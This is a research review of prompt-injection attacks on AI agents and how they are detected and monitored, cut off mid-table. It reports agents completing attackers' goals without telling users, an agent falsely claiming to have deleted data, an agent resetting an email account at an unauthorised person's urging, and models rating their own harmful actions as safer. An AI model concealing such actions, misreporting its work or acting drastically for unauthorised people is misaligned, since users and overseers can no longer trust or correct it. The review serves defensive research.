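To find out how often agents stay silent unprompted, a tester needs attacks that don't ask for silence. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, ran four existing attacks of this kind through AgentDojo, using 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. They then sorted the successes by what the agent's final reply contained. A success was overt if the reply mentioned something that belonged only to the attacker's task, such as an unfamiliar bank account or an action the user hadn't requested. Otherwise it was covert. Every success falls into one group or the other, so

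attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

Their results with no defence in place add up to 2,087 successes, of which 997 (48%) were covert. The right-hand column covers only the attack in which the planted text was disguised as a message from the user.

| Agent's model | Successes | Covert | Covert share | Covert share, false message from the user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
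| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 451 | 337 | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 576 | 376 | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 423 | 121 | 29% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 163 | 26% | 54% |
| All four | 2,087 | 997 | 48% | 71% |

(Gemini faced only three of the four attacks.)

Whether an agent stayed silent about a successful attack depended as much on the type of attack as on the model. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that imitated the formatting of a conversation succeeded in 32.1% of cases, but covertly in only 2.6%. An attack that faked a message from the user succeeded in 22.0% of cases, and covertly in 11.8%. The faked message is therefore worse for a user who relies on the agent's replies to learn of trouble, despite its lower overall success rate. Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested Llama on a separate benchmark, where none of the formatting attack's 250 successes was covert, compared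 with 108 of the faked message's 200.

Their explanation for the silence is that an agent's final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. If the email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger and then stops, its reply is likely to mention the forwarding, but if it then goes back to look up the delivery date, the reply is likely to give only the date. The agent had returned to the user's task after completing the attacker's in 67.7% of the covert successes, and had stopped after the attacker's task in 70.9% of the overt ones. Conversely, a success was covert 68% of the time when the agent resumed the user's task and 29% of the time when it did not. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the attacks, which could affect both whether the agent resumed the user's task and how it worded its reply.

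An agent can stay silent in this way without intending to deceive, if it just finishes the job and answers the question. A correct and complete answer is therefore no evidence that the agent did nothing else while producing it.

An attack can also count as overt even if the agent suspected nothing. A reply that confirms a password change is overt, for example, because the user could have noticed the change from it. The 52% of successful attacks that were overt is therefore an upper limit on how often these agents warned the user, and actual warnings may have been much rarer.

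Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the replies and compared its labels with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 successful attacks. GPT-4o counted 198 as covert and the annotators 201. Such close totals make a large bias unlikely, though the labels may still have differed on individual cases. A bigger concern is that all four agents ran on models well behind the current ones, so the percentages may not carry over to newer agents.

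A defence can also reduce successful attacks without making the remaining ones easier to see. Task Shield, which compares each proposed tool call with the user's request, cut the success rate of the false message against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.8% to 12.3%, but the share of successful attacks that were covert rose from 83% to 94%. Evaluations of a defence should therefore report the covert rate before and after, as well as the total success rate.

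### What the reasoning reveals

If an agent's final reply doesn't mention an attack, a tester has to look at its reasoning to find out whether it noticed. Jia and colleagues measured how much the reasoning reveals. They restarted each agent from the moment it read the planted text, and for most agents they repeated each situation eight times with step-by-step reasoning switched off and four times with it on. If all the repeats of a situation end the same way, the outcome was probably settled once the agent had read the text, but if they differ, something that happened afterwards decided it.

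They summarise this in a number, V, the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed at the moment of reading:

V = variance of p across situations / m(1 − m)

Here p is the agent's probability of following the attack from a given situation, and m is the average of p over all situations. Suppose there are two situations, and the agent follows the attack 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. Then m is 0.5, the variance of p is 0.16, and V is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

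Across the four AgentDojo settings, V for Qwen3-8B was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. Without reasoning, the agent had almost always decided what to do once it had read the planted text. With reasoning, the outcome was still partly open at that point and settled gradually as the agent reasoned. Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway through and had the agent continue from there. On banking tasks, the agent ended the same way as in the original run in 73% of cases when it continued from the first 30% of the reasoning, and in 84% when it continued from the first 70%.

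An early mention of the attack is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do. In the banking situations where repeats ended differently, the agent was, if anything, more likely to follow the attack in runs where it mentioned it early, though Jia and colleagues give no exact percentages. They conclude that early reasoning shows whether the agent noticed the injection, but not whether it will obey. An agent can notice the planted text in this sense, and even discuss it at length, while taking it for a note from its user. A tester should record separately whether the agent mentions the text and whether it doubts the text.

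Reasoning seems to matter most when the agent must weigh two requests that both appear legitimate. On banking tasks, it lowered V from 0.91 to 0.66 when the planted text was disguised as a message from the user, but only from 0.94 to 0.88 when the text was an open demand that the agent ignore its instructions. Jia and colleagues think the difference arises because the agent deliberates over the conflict between the requests, though they have not tested this causally.

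An agent can also follow an attack without mentioning it. In the first half of its reasoning in one banking run, the agent looked for last month's bill, concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, and did not mention a password. It then changed the account password as the attacker wanted, and did the same in all four continuations from that point. All six monitors that read this reasoning rated the danger near zero. Judging whether an agent noticed an attack only from what it wrote will miss cases like this one.

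A capable monitor can still learn a lot from the reasoning. Jia and colleagues estimated the highest AUROC that any monitor could reach when comparing runs from the same situation. The two weaker monitors fell significantly short of that ceiling in all 15 comparisons, but the three stronger ones did so in only 3 of 18. These results are exploratory because the researchers added the stronger monitors after seeing the weaker ones fail.

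The effect of reasoning on an agent's safety varies by model. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the attack in 32% of runs, down from 42%, but the rate rose from 6% to 51% for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B and from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company should therefore test its agent with the same reasoning setting it will use in deployment. All the results come from AgentDojo, and the most detailed ones come from two small Qwen models.

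### Fraud met during routine work

Tests built on AgentDojo mostly plant instructions, but a real inbox also contains ordinary fraud aimed at whoever opens it. 1Password, which sells a password manager, built the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM) around such fraud. The agent gets a workplace task that involves opening emails, clicking links, fetching stored passwords or filling in login forms, and it encounters the threat while doing the task. In a recording that 1Password published, an agent running on GPT-5.2 encounters a fake message from IT security asking it to reset its login verification through a malicious site.

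The benchmark addresses the gap between recognising an attack when asked and noticing it unprompted. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* quotes Jason Meller, a vice president at the company, as saying that every frontier model can identify a phishing page on request. As agents with access to email and a password vault, the same models can still carry out the scam. Safety scores ranged from 38% to 92%, according to the company's demonstration text as reproduced in SecuritySenses' *Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM) Demo*. (A summary by NHIMG gives the lowest score as 35%.)

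1Password then gave each model a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats before acting, and critical failures fell from 65 to 2. If that result holds up, many of the failures happened because the models weren't using an ability they already had.

This result warrants caution because the company has a commercial interest in how agents handle passwords, and it wrote both the scenarios and the document that improved the scores. It has published the benchmark, the document and the results, so outsiders can check them. A stricter trial would use scenarios that the company had never seen when it wrote the document, and attackers who had read the document. It would also count the legitimate logins that a more cautious agent refuses, since an agent can avoid every phishing page by never logging in.

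### Pressure from several people over two weeks

Benchmarks usually score one task at a time, with one user and one attacker. *Agents of Chaos* describes a less structured exercise from February 2026, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had long-term memory, email accounts, Discord access and unrestricted use of a command line. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

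In the first of the paper's eleven case studies, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email concerned. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under continued pressure, it offered to reset the email account instead, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

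Ash evidently recognized that the step was drastic, and it asked for confirmation before acting. But the confirmation came from the person applying the pressure, who had no authority over the agent. Ash's question protected nobody, and a scorer should not count it as reporting, because a report has to reach the person whose interests are at stake.

Agents' reports can also be false. In several of the case studies, an agent said it had completed a task when the system's state showed otherwise, for example by claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A tester should therefore check the agent's final reply against the state of the environment.

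*Agents of Chaos* aims to show that such failures exist and does not try to estimate how often they occur. The security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels, but the study's setup ignored this advice. The episodes are most useful as ideas for test cases, particularly where several people talk to the same agent and only some are allowed to instruct it.

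### Injection rates in recent system cards

Several developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany their models. Figures from the summer of 2026 are much lower than many earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports that this benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

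TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's tests, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The companies used different attacks, so we can't tell from the 3.77% and the 0.2% which model is safer.

How far such figures overtake the older ones depends on which older figure one picks. Here are several for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did best in the public competition:

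| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Replay of winning attacks from the competition | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser attacker, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser attacker, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

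The rates for strong attacks come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser rates come from Anthropic. The safest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same benchmark, where the attack success rate fell by more than half in one generation. Other comparisons give different impressions of the improvement. Opus 5's 0.2% looks like a modest gain over the 0.5% from the competition, while its zero looks like a solution next to the 8.0% in the browser.

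If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (the rate at which all 129 attacks would fail 5% of the time). Zero in 129 is a strong result for ordinary use, but an attacker who can reach thousands of agents might still succeed against some of them.

Average success rates also obscure differences between scenarios. If each strong attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, so some scenarios must have resisted many attempts while others failed quickly. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, they succeeded in 17.8%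 of single attempts and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Attackers that adapt to their target also do better than a fixed list of attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was 0.5% on the general benchmark, but according to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attempts by Gray Swan's adaptive tool succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.

These are all attack success rates, which estimate how often an agent follows an attack but not how often it then fails to tell the user. As agents follow fewer attacks, this failure becomes harder to study because testers have fewer successful attacks to examine. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, collecting ten would take about 5,000 attempts.

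## Asking the model to check itself

An agent that seldom raises an alarm on its own might still give a useful answer when asked. Without adding another model, a developer can ask the agent whether anyone has altered its context or its own words, and whether the action it took was safe. Published experiments suggest that models answer the first question poorly, and that they answer the second less well when it comes in the same conversation as the action.

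### Recognising words the model did not write

A language model's earlier output is returned to it as text in its context, with labels marking which parts came from the user and which from the model. Anyone who can edit the stored conversation, including an attacker who gained access to it, can add text under the model's label. Safety researchers routinely insert such text, called a prefill, to see how a model continues from a state it would seldom reach on its own.

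Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models can tell that text has been inserted into their responses. They avoided moral questions, because a model that disowns an inserted confession of fraud may only be objecting to fraud. Instead, they had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions of taste, such as whether one prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it always chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 of them.

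Wang and colleagues next inserted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a whole earlier answer. In the main comparison, the inserted text favoured the option that the model did not prefer. The model continued from there, and they scored its *detection* and *resistance*. For detection, they told the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier words and made it choose, without reasoning first, between two verdicts, in effect "me" and "not me". For resistance, another model judged whether the final answer had moved away from the inserted position.

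Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and none of the untouched conversations. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of untouched cases correctly left alone. For insertions in the reasoning, that is (35% + 100%)/2, or about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average doesn't show that the model missed about two thirds of these insertions and raised no false alarms.

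Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored above chance, but Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 7.9% of its own untouched reasoning and Sonnet 4.5 up to 4.0% of its own untouched answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything.

Detection and resistance often came apart. Here are the mixed cases for Opus 4.5, as shares of all its trials:

| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but went along with it | Resisted it but did not flag it |
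|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance seem to depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but resistance barely changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. The Claude models apparently detected insertions by recognising unfamiliar prose and resisted them by returning to their usual preference, and neither requires knowing that somebody had edited the conversation. Detection also fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own answers, so a careful forger would evade detection more often than these averages suggest.

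In longer and more realistic transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that a model's verdict on whether a transcript was its own could depend on incidental formatting. Their test software had left hidden tags in some messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed the results substantially. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim coding sessions as their own if the sessions had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding sessions it saw, including most of its own successful ones. When the transcript showed an agent doing something seriously wrong, Opus 4.5 disowned it 88% of the time. There were no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison, so it is unknown how often Opus 4.5 would have disowned its own.

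### Asking directly and waiting for a remark

Results depend heavily on how the model is asked. Under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models about tampering before they answered also raised detection but led to more false alarms on untouched conversations.

Models hardly ever mention tampering unless they are asked about it. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues created 2,772 test items by replacing some of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations from public collections. When asked for the probability of tampering and similar judgements, several of the 14 models did well, and Opus 4.6 reached the highest AUROC, 0.80. When asked only to continue the task, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Agents that encounter planted material during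 a task show the same gap between what they identify when asked and what they report unprompted.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, got weaker results even when they asked the models directly. They altered the written reasoning of four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on half of a set of exam questions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models that were not warned performed at chance. Models told that changes were possible did slightly better, but often by too little to rule out luck. On two of the three question sets, most models could not reliably detect that the second half of their reasoning was missing.

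The models were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they were looking for odd text in general and had no special knowledge of what they had written. When told that one step had changed and asked to find it, they located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but found a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few per cent of cases. In a separate test of whether models could detect a change at all, Napa and colleagues inserted a step that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the rest, and accuracy dropped well below 50%. This is discouraging for detecting manipulation, because a competent manipulator would keep the inserted text relevant.

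### Swapping a word while the model writes

A cruder alteration should be easier to notice. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used software to replace the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", every time a model wrote it. The model then continued from the altered text. Nineteen open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) each answered 100 factual questions, tested with 101 different substitute words, without being asked whether anything was wrong.

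A jury of three other models then labelled the replies. One label was for remarking that a word was out of place, and a stricter one was for stating that a word had been substituted. Cetoli also measured surprisal, which shows how unexpected the model found each word piece (or token) it went on to write:

surprisal = −ln P(token | everything before it)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30. The table covers eight of the nineteen models.

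| Model | Remarked on the odd word | Stated that a word was substituted | Still answered correctly | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 1.3% | 48% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 46% | 0.0% | 37% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 0.1% | 38% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 0.0% | 32% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 0.0% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 0.0% | 47% | 0.10 |
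| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 0.0% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 0.0% | 48% | 0.30 |

Across all nineteen models, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, and fewer than one in a thousand attributed it to a substitution. Neither a model's size nor a built-in reasoning mode predicted whether it would remark on the word. Most replies, between 62% and 97% depending on the model, became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word.

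Models that did comment usually invented an innocent explanation. After "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B blamed the user for a typo the user had not made. An explanation like this may be worse than silence for someone who relies on an agent's reports, because it gives them a reason to stop looking for the real cause.

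Surprisal rose in every model, by between 0.06 and 0.54, which means the tokens that followed a swap were on average 6% to 42% less likely than those in an undisturbed answer. The rise was unrelated to how often a model remarked on swaps. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on 13% of them. Cetoli interprets this as a gap between what the model registers and what it can say. A smaller claim seems safer, since any program that predicts text will be less certain of what comes after a nonsense word, whether or not it could in principle identify the cause.

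Almost no replies named the substitution, partly because of how the test worked. If a model tried to write that someone had replaced "the", the test would have replaced that word too. One reply said that "lantern" had been replaced with "lantern". The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card. Even so, a model that dismisses "rowboat" as its own mistake is unlikely to report subtler interference reliably.

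### Adding a concept to the model's internal activity

Other researchers alter the numbers inside the model and leave the text alone. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found the pattern for a concept by subtraction. For "bread", he recorded the activations on a request to talk about bread and took away the average for requests about other words:

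v(bread) = activations(bread) − average activations(other words)

He then added a multiple of v(bread) to the activations of one layer while the model read a prompt. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts into the model and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought, identified it correctly and did both before the word had appeared in its answer. (A model that has already written about bread could work out the rest by reading its own output.)

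Lindsey calls the models' ability to detect injected thoughts "highly unreliable". Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the thought was injected at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the ordinary Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

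Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and only then asked about it. To answer correctly, the model had to draw on traces left from the first exchange. They read off the probability the model gave to "yes", which is more sensitive than counting answers:

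| Prompt | "Yes" with nothing injected | "Yes" after an injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document arguing that introspection is possible | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how information from earlier text reaches later processing and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. It raised detection of injected concepts by almost 40 percentage points and false positives by only 0.6. The injection barely changed the model's answers to factual questions with a clear yes or no, so the document hadn't just made the model agreeable. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". But an injection shifted answers by up to 25.8 points on questions that people commonly get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

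The internal signal was much clearer than the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's last step, which converts activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100%. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, before the model produced any word. Without the document, the same model would almost always have answered "no".

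*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a plausible account of that suppression, based mainly on another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Some components of the network promote "no" as the default answer to this kind of question, and other components, which respond to the injection, have to switch them off before the model can answer "yes". The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having internal states. When they removed the pattern of activity associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

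A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened to it, but no prompt reliably gets models to report what happened. The document that helped Qwen-32B reduced Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. To use the clearer internal signal, a developer would have to read the activations directly instead of relying on the model's answer.

### Why a persuasive lie is harder to notice

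These experiments don't involve lies, and there are good reasons to doubt that the ability to detect an injected concept would carry over to detecting them. When the concept of bread is injected while the model reads a question about an experiment, nothing in the text accounts for the resulting activity. But a forged notice about a supplier's bank details reaches the model as ordinary text and produces the activity expected from such a notice.

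The point can be made exactly. Suppose that a genuine notice and a forged one have the same wording and arrive with the same surrounding text. The model's activations are then identical in both cases, and so is its chance of raising an alarm:

P(alarm | forged) = P(alarm | genuine)

If a forged email is identical to a genuine one, the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate and the AUROC is 0.5, however well the model can inspect itself. Real forgeries usually differ from genuine emails, perhaps in the sender's address or an unusual urgency. A model might well notice these details, but it would do so by reading the email carefully, which any other reader could do too.

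It is also unclear how much a model inspects itself even when it passes the test. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that earlier experiments lacked, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported an injected thought here too. When given a third possible answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have been reacting to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test doesn't establish that models can introspect, but they don't conclude that models can't.

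A general sense that something is odd could still help a model catch clumsy attacks, since the models did react to the odd prompt about an obsession. But a model relying on it would miss some of the most dangerous messages, because a good lie is designed to seem normal, and would flag harmless ones, because much honest correspondence is strange.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests why an agent might not disown an action it took because of a lie. He inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's answer to an unrelated request, and in its next turn the model called the answer an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the inserted word, the model accepted the answer as intentional. It seems to have judged whether it meant the word partly by checking that earlier activity. An agent that has read and believed the forged notice would intend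 to pay the new account before it pays, so the same check would presumably confirm that it meant to.

### Having the model review its own actions

The model can also be asked to judge what it has done, without being asked about tampering. Coding agents review their own changes in this way, and some assistants rate the risk of an action before or after they take it. If the model can see that an action is dangerous, it can stop the action whatever the cause, even if it doesn't know that anyone has deceived it.

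Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They compared three arrangements:

- *Same turn*: the model produces the action and rates it within one response.
- *Previous turn*: the action appears in the conversation as something the model has already written, and the user then asks for a rating.
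- *Fresh context*: a new conversation starts, and the action appears in the user's message as material to assess.

The experiments also varied who had really produced the action. In some runs the model rated its own work, and in others it rated work by another model or a person. The study covered ten models from the Claude, Gemini, Gemma and GPT families, most of them from 2025.

In one of the tests, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. In another, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, made to look as if they came from its maintainers, to steer the model towards insecure solutions. They kept only the cases where the model had followed the planted comment, then asked how risky the result was and whether to approve it. Other tests involved phishing emails, fake technical support and malware warnings, or an office assistant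 that could leak confidential documents. Simpler tests used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. Every model did this in at least some of the tests, though the effect was weaker and less consistent in the simpler ones. The tests with planted comments are the closest match to a manipulated agent, because the model was reviewing the result of an attack that had already worked on it. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction when the code was presented as its own.

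Only the bug fixes had an objective standard, which was whether they passed the software's tests. In a fresh context, the models rated a bad fix above a good one in 1% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). This rose to 8% when the fix appeared in a previous turn (0.92) and 11% when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn (0.89). Most of the increase came from bad fixes, the ones a review most needs to catch, because their ratings rose more than those of good fixes.

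Some individual ratings moved much further. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it gave a rating and found no consistent effect on the bias.

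The bias hardly depends on telling the model whose work it is reviewing. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the insecure code, that another model had, or nothing, and a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output and the model really had produced it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes by GPT-5 in the same positions, the AUROC remained at 0.99. The phishing and malware tests were a partial exception, because ratings shifted even though the rating model had not produced the actions.

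Khullar and colleagues did not establish what causes the bias. They mention people's tendency to defend their past decisions, but only as an analogy. Their tests were short and simple, unlike the long conversations in which real agents work, so the size of the bias in a deployed agent remains unknown.

### Where the review should take place

The review should take place in a new conversation, with the proposed action in the user's message. Adding "was that safe?" to the end of the agent's own conversation takes less computation, because the computer can reuse its work on the earlier text, but this is one of the arrangements that made the ratings worse. Rewording the question to attribute the action to somebody else does not remove the need to move the action to a new conversation.

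The reviewer can be the same model and still avoid this particular bias if it works in a fresh context, where a model's ratings of its own bug fixes were very accurate. The reviewer does need the exact text of the user's original request, because a summary by a manipulated agent could repeat the attacker's version of events.

Developers should test the reviewer on actions the agent has just produced, at the same point in the conversation as in real use. A fixed set of examples written by people or other models can make the reviewer look better than it is. For the bug fixes, testing on such a set would have given an AUROC of 0.99, while the same setup scored 0.89 on the model's own work. An alarm threshold chosen on the test examples would therefore have let through more bad fixes than the developer expected.

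Moving the review removes the leniency, but a reviewer that reads the forged notice can still be deceived by it, as can any monitor that reads the attacker's words. The code fixes in Khullar and colleagues' experiment were in a sense easy to check, because a good reader can see a flaw in code, whereas a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment.

### Training agents to report themselves

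The strongest result in favour of self-reporting comes from *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, on OpenAI's alignment blog. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved, and this worked better than outside monitors of comparable ability. For GPT-4.1, undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%. Those agents were misbehaving knowingly, since their training examples came from runs in which their instructions gave them a hidden task to pursue alongside the user's. If an assistant pays a thief because it believes a forged notice, it has no hidden task to report. The agents also reported themselves less often when a prompt relabelled the hidden task as a legitimate activity, and a con artist's story similarly makes a fraudulent payment look legitimate.

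## Building a monitor outside the agent

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. A malicious user who could run programs could write one that took control of the operating system and switched off its protections. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a check that stands between every program and everything it might use, which he called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the monitor looks up what the user behind that program may do and refuses anything else. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

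1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It is always invoked.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other requirements themselves. If people can't test the mechanism completely, they have no grounds for believing it works in every case. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user's program. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

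A short program that holds each payment until it has compared the account with an approved list can meet all three requirements. A language model can't meet the third, because nobody can test how it responds to every possible text. If ordinary code calls the model and enforces its outputs, the model's judgement is the only part that developers can't verify.

### Visibility and isolation

A monitor also needs enough information to recognise an attack. Garfinkel and Rosenblum described the difficulty in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). Security software can inspect almost everything on the computer it runs on, but an intruder who takes over that computer can stop the software from detecting the attack or make it report falsehoods. Software that monitors only network traffic is harder to tamper with but provides little information about what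 is happening inside the computer. An intruder can defeat a monitor by tampering with it or by disguising the intrusion, and a design that makes one of these harder often makes the other easier.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the protected system as a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and placed the monitor outside it with direct access to its memory and processor. This kept most of the visibility a monitor would have inside the system. But the monitor had to interpret raw memory using assumptions about the operating system that an intruder might make false, so they advise treating everything read from the protected system as "tainted".

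An agent that checks itself sees everything in its context but has no isolation from any manipulative text there. A separate monitor that is also a language model still has to trade visibility against isolation, because any passage that helps it understand the situation may also let an attacker influence its verdict.

### Where the monitor stands

A monitor can scan an email before the agent reads it and remove any attack it finds, so the agent never encounters that attack. But the monitor has to judge the text without being able to check what the agent does with it.

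In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two text scanners on agents built on small open models. The scanners caught 51% to 67% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 37% to 47% of the other cases. These figures may understate the scanners' abilities, because the test counted only attacks that had steered the agent as positives, so correctly flagging a failed attack could have been counted as a false alarm.

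A monitor can also check each tool call before it runs. It doesn't need to determine whether someone deceived the agent, since a dangerous deletion is worth stopping even if it was an honest mistake. However, the check delays every action it covers and can miss harm from a series of individually acceptable actions. It also can't stop a harmful recommendation that the agent writes to its user, because it involves no tool call.

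A review after the run can cover the whole series of actions. It comes too late to prevent harm, but it can help an operator undo damage and find out how well the earlier checks work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a review of coding sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those where an automatic monitor approved them. Anthropic didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gap.

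### What the monitor reads

| Material | What it can tell the monitor | How an attacker can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | What the user authorised | Hardly at all, unless the attacker is the user |
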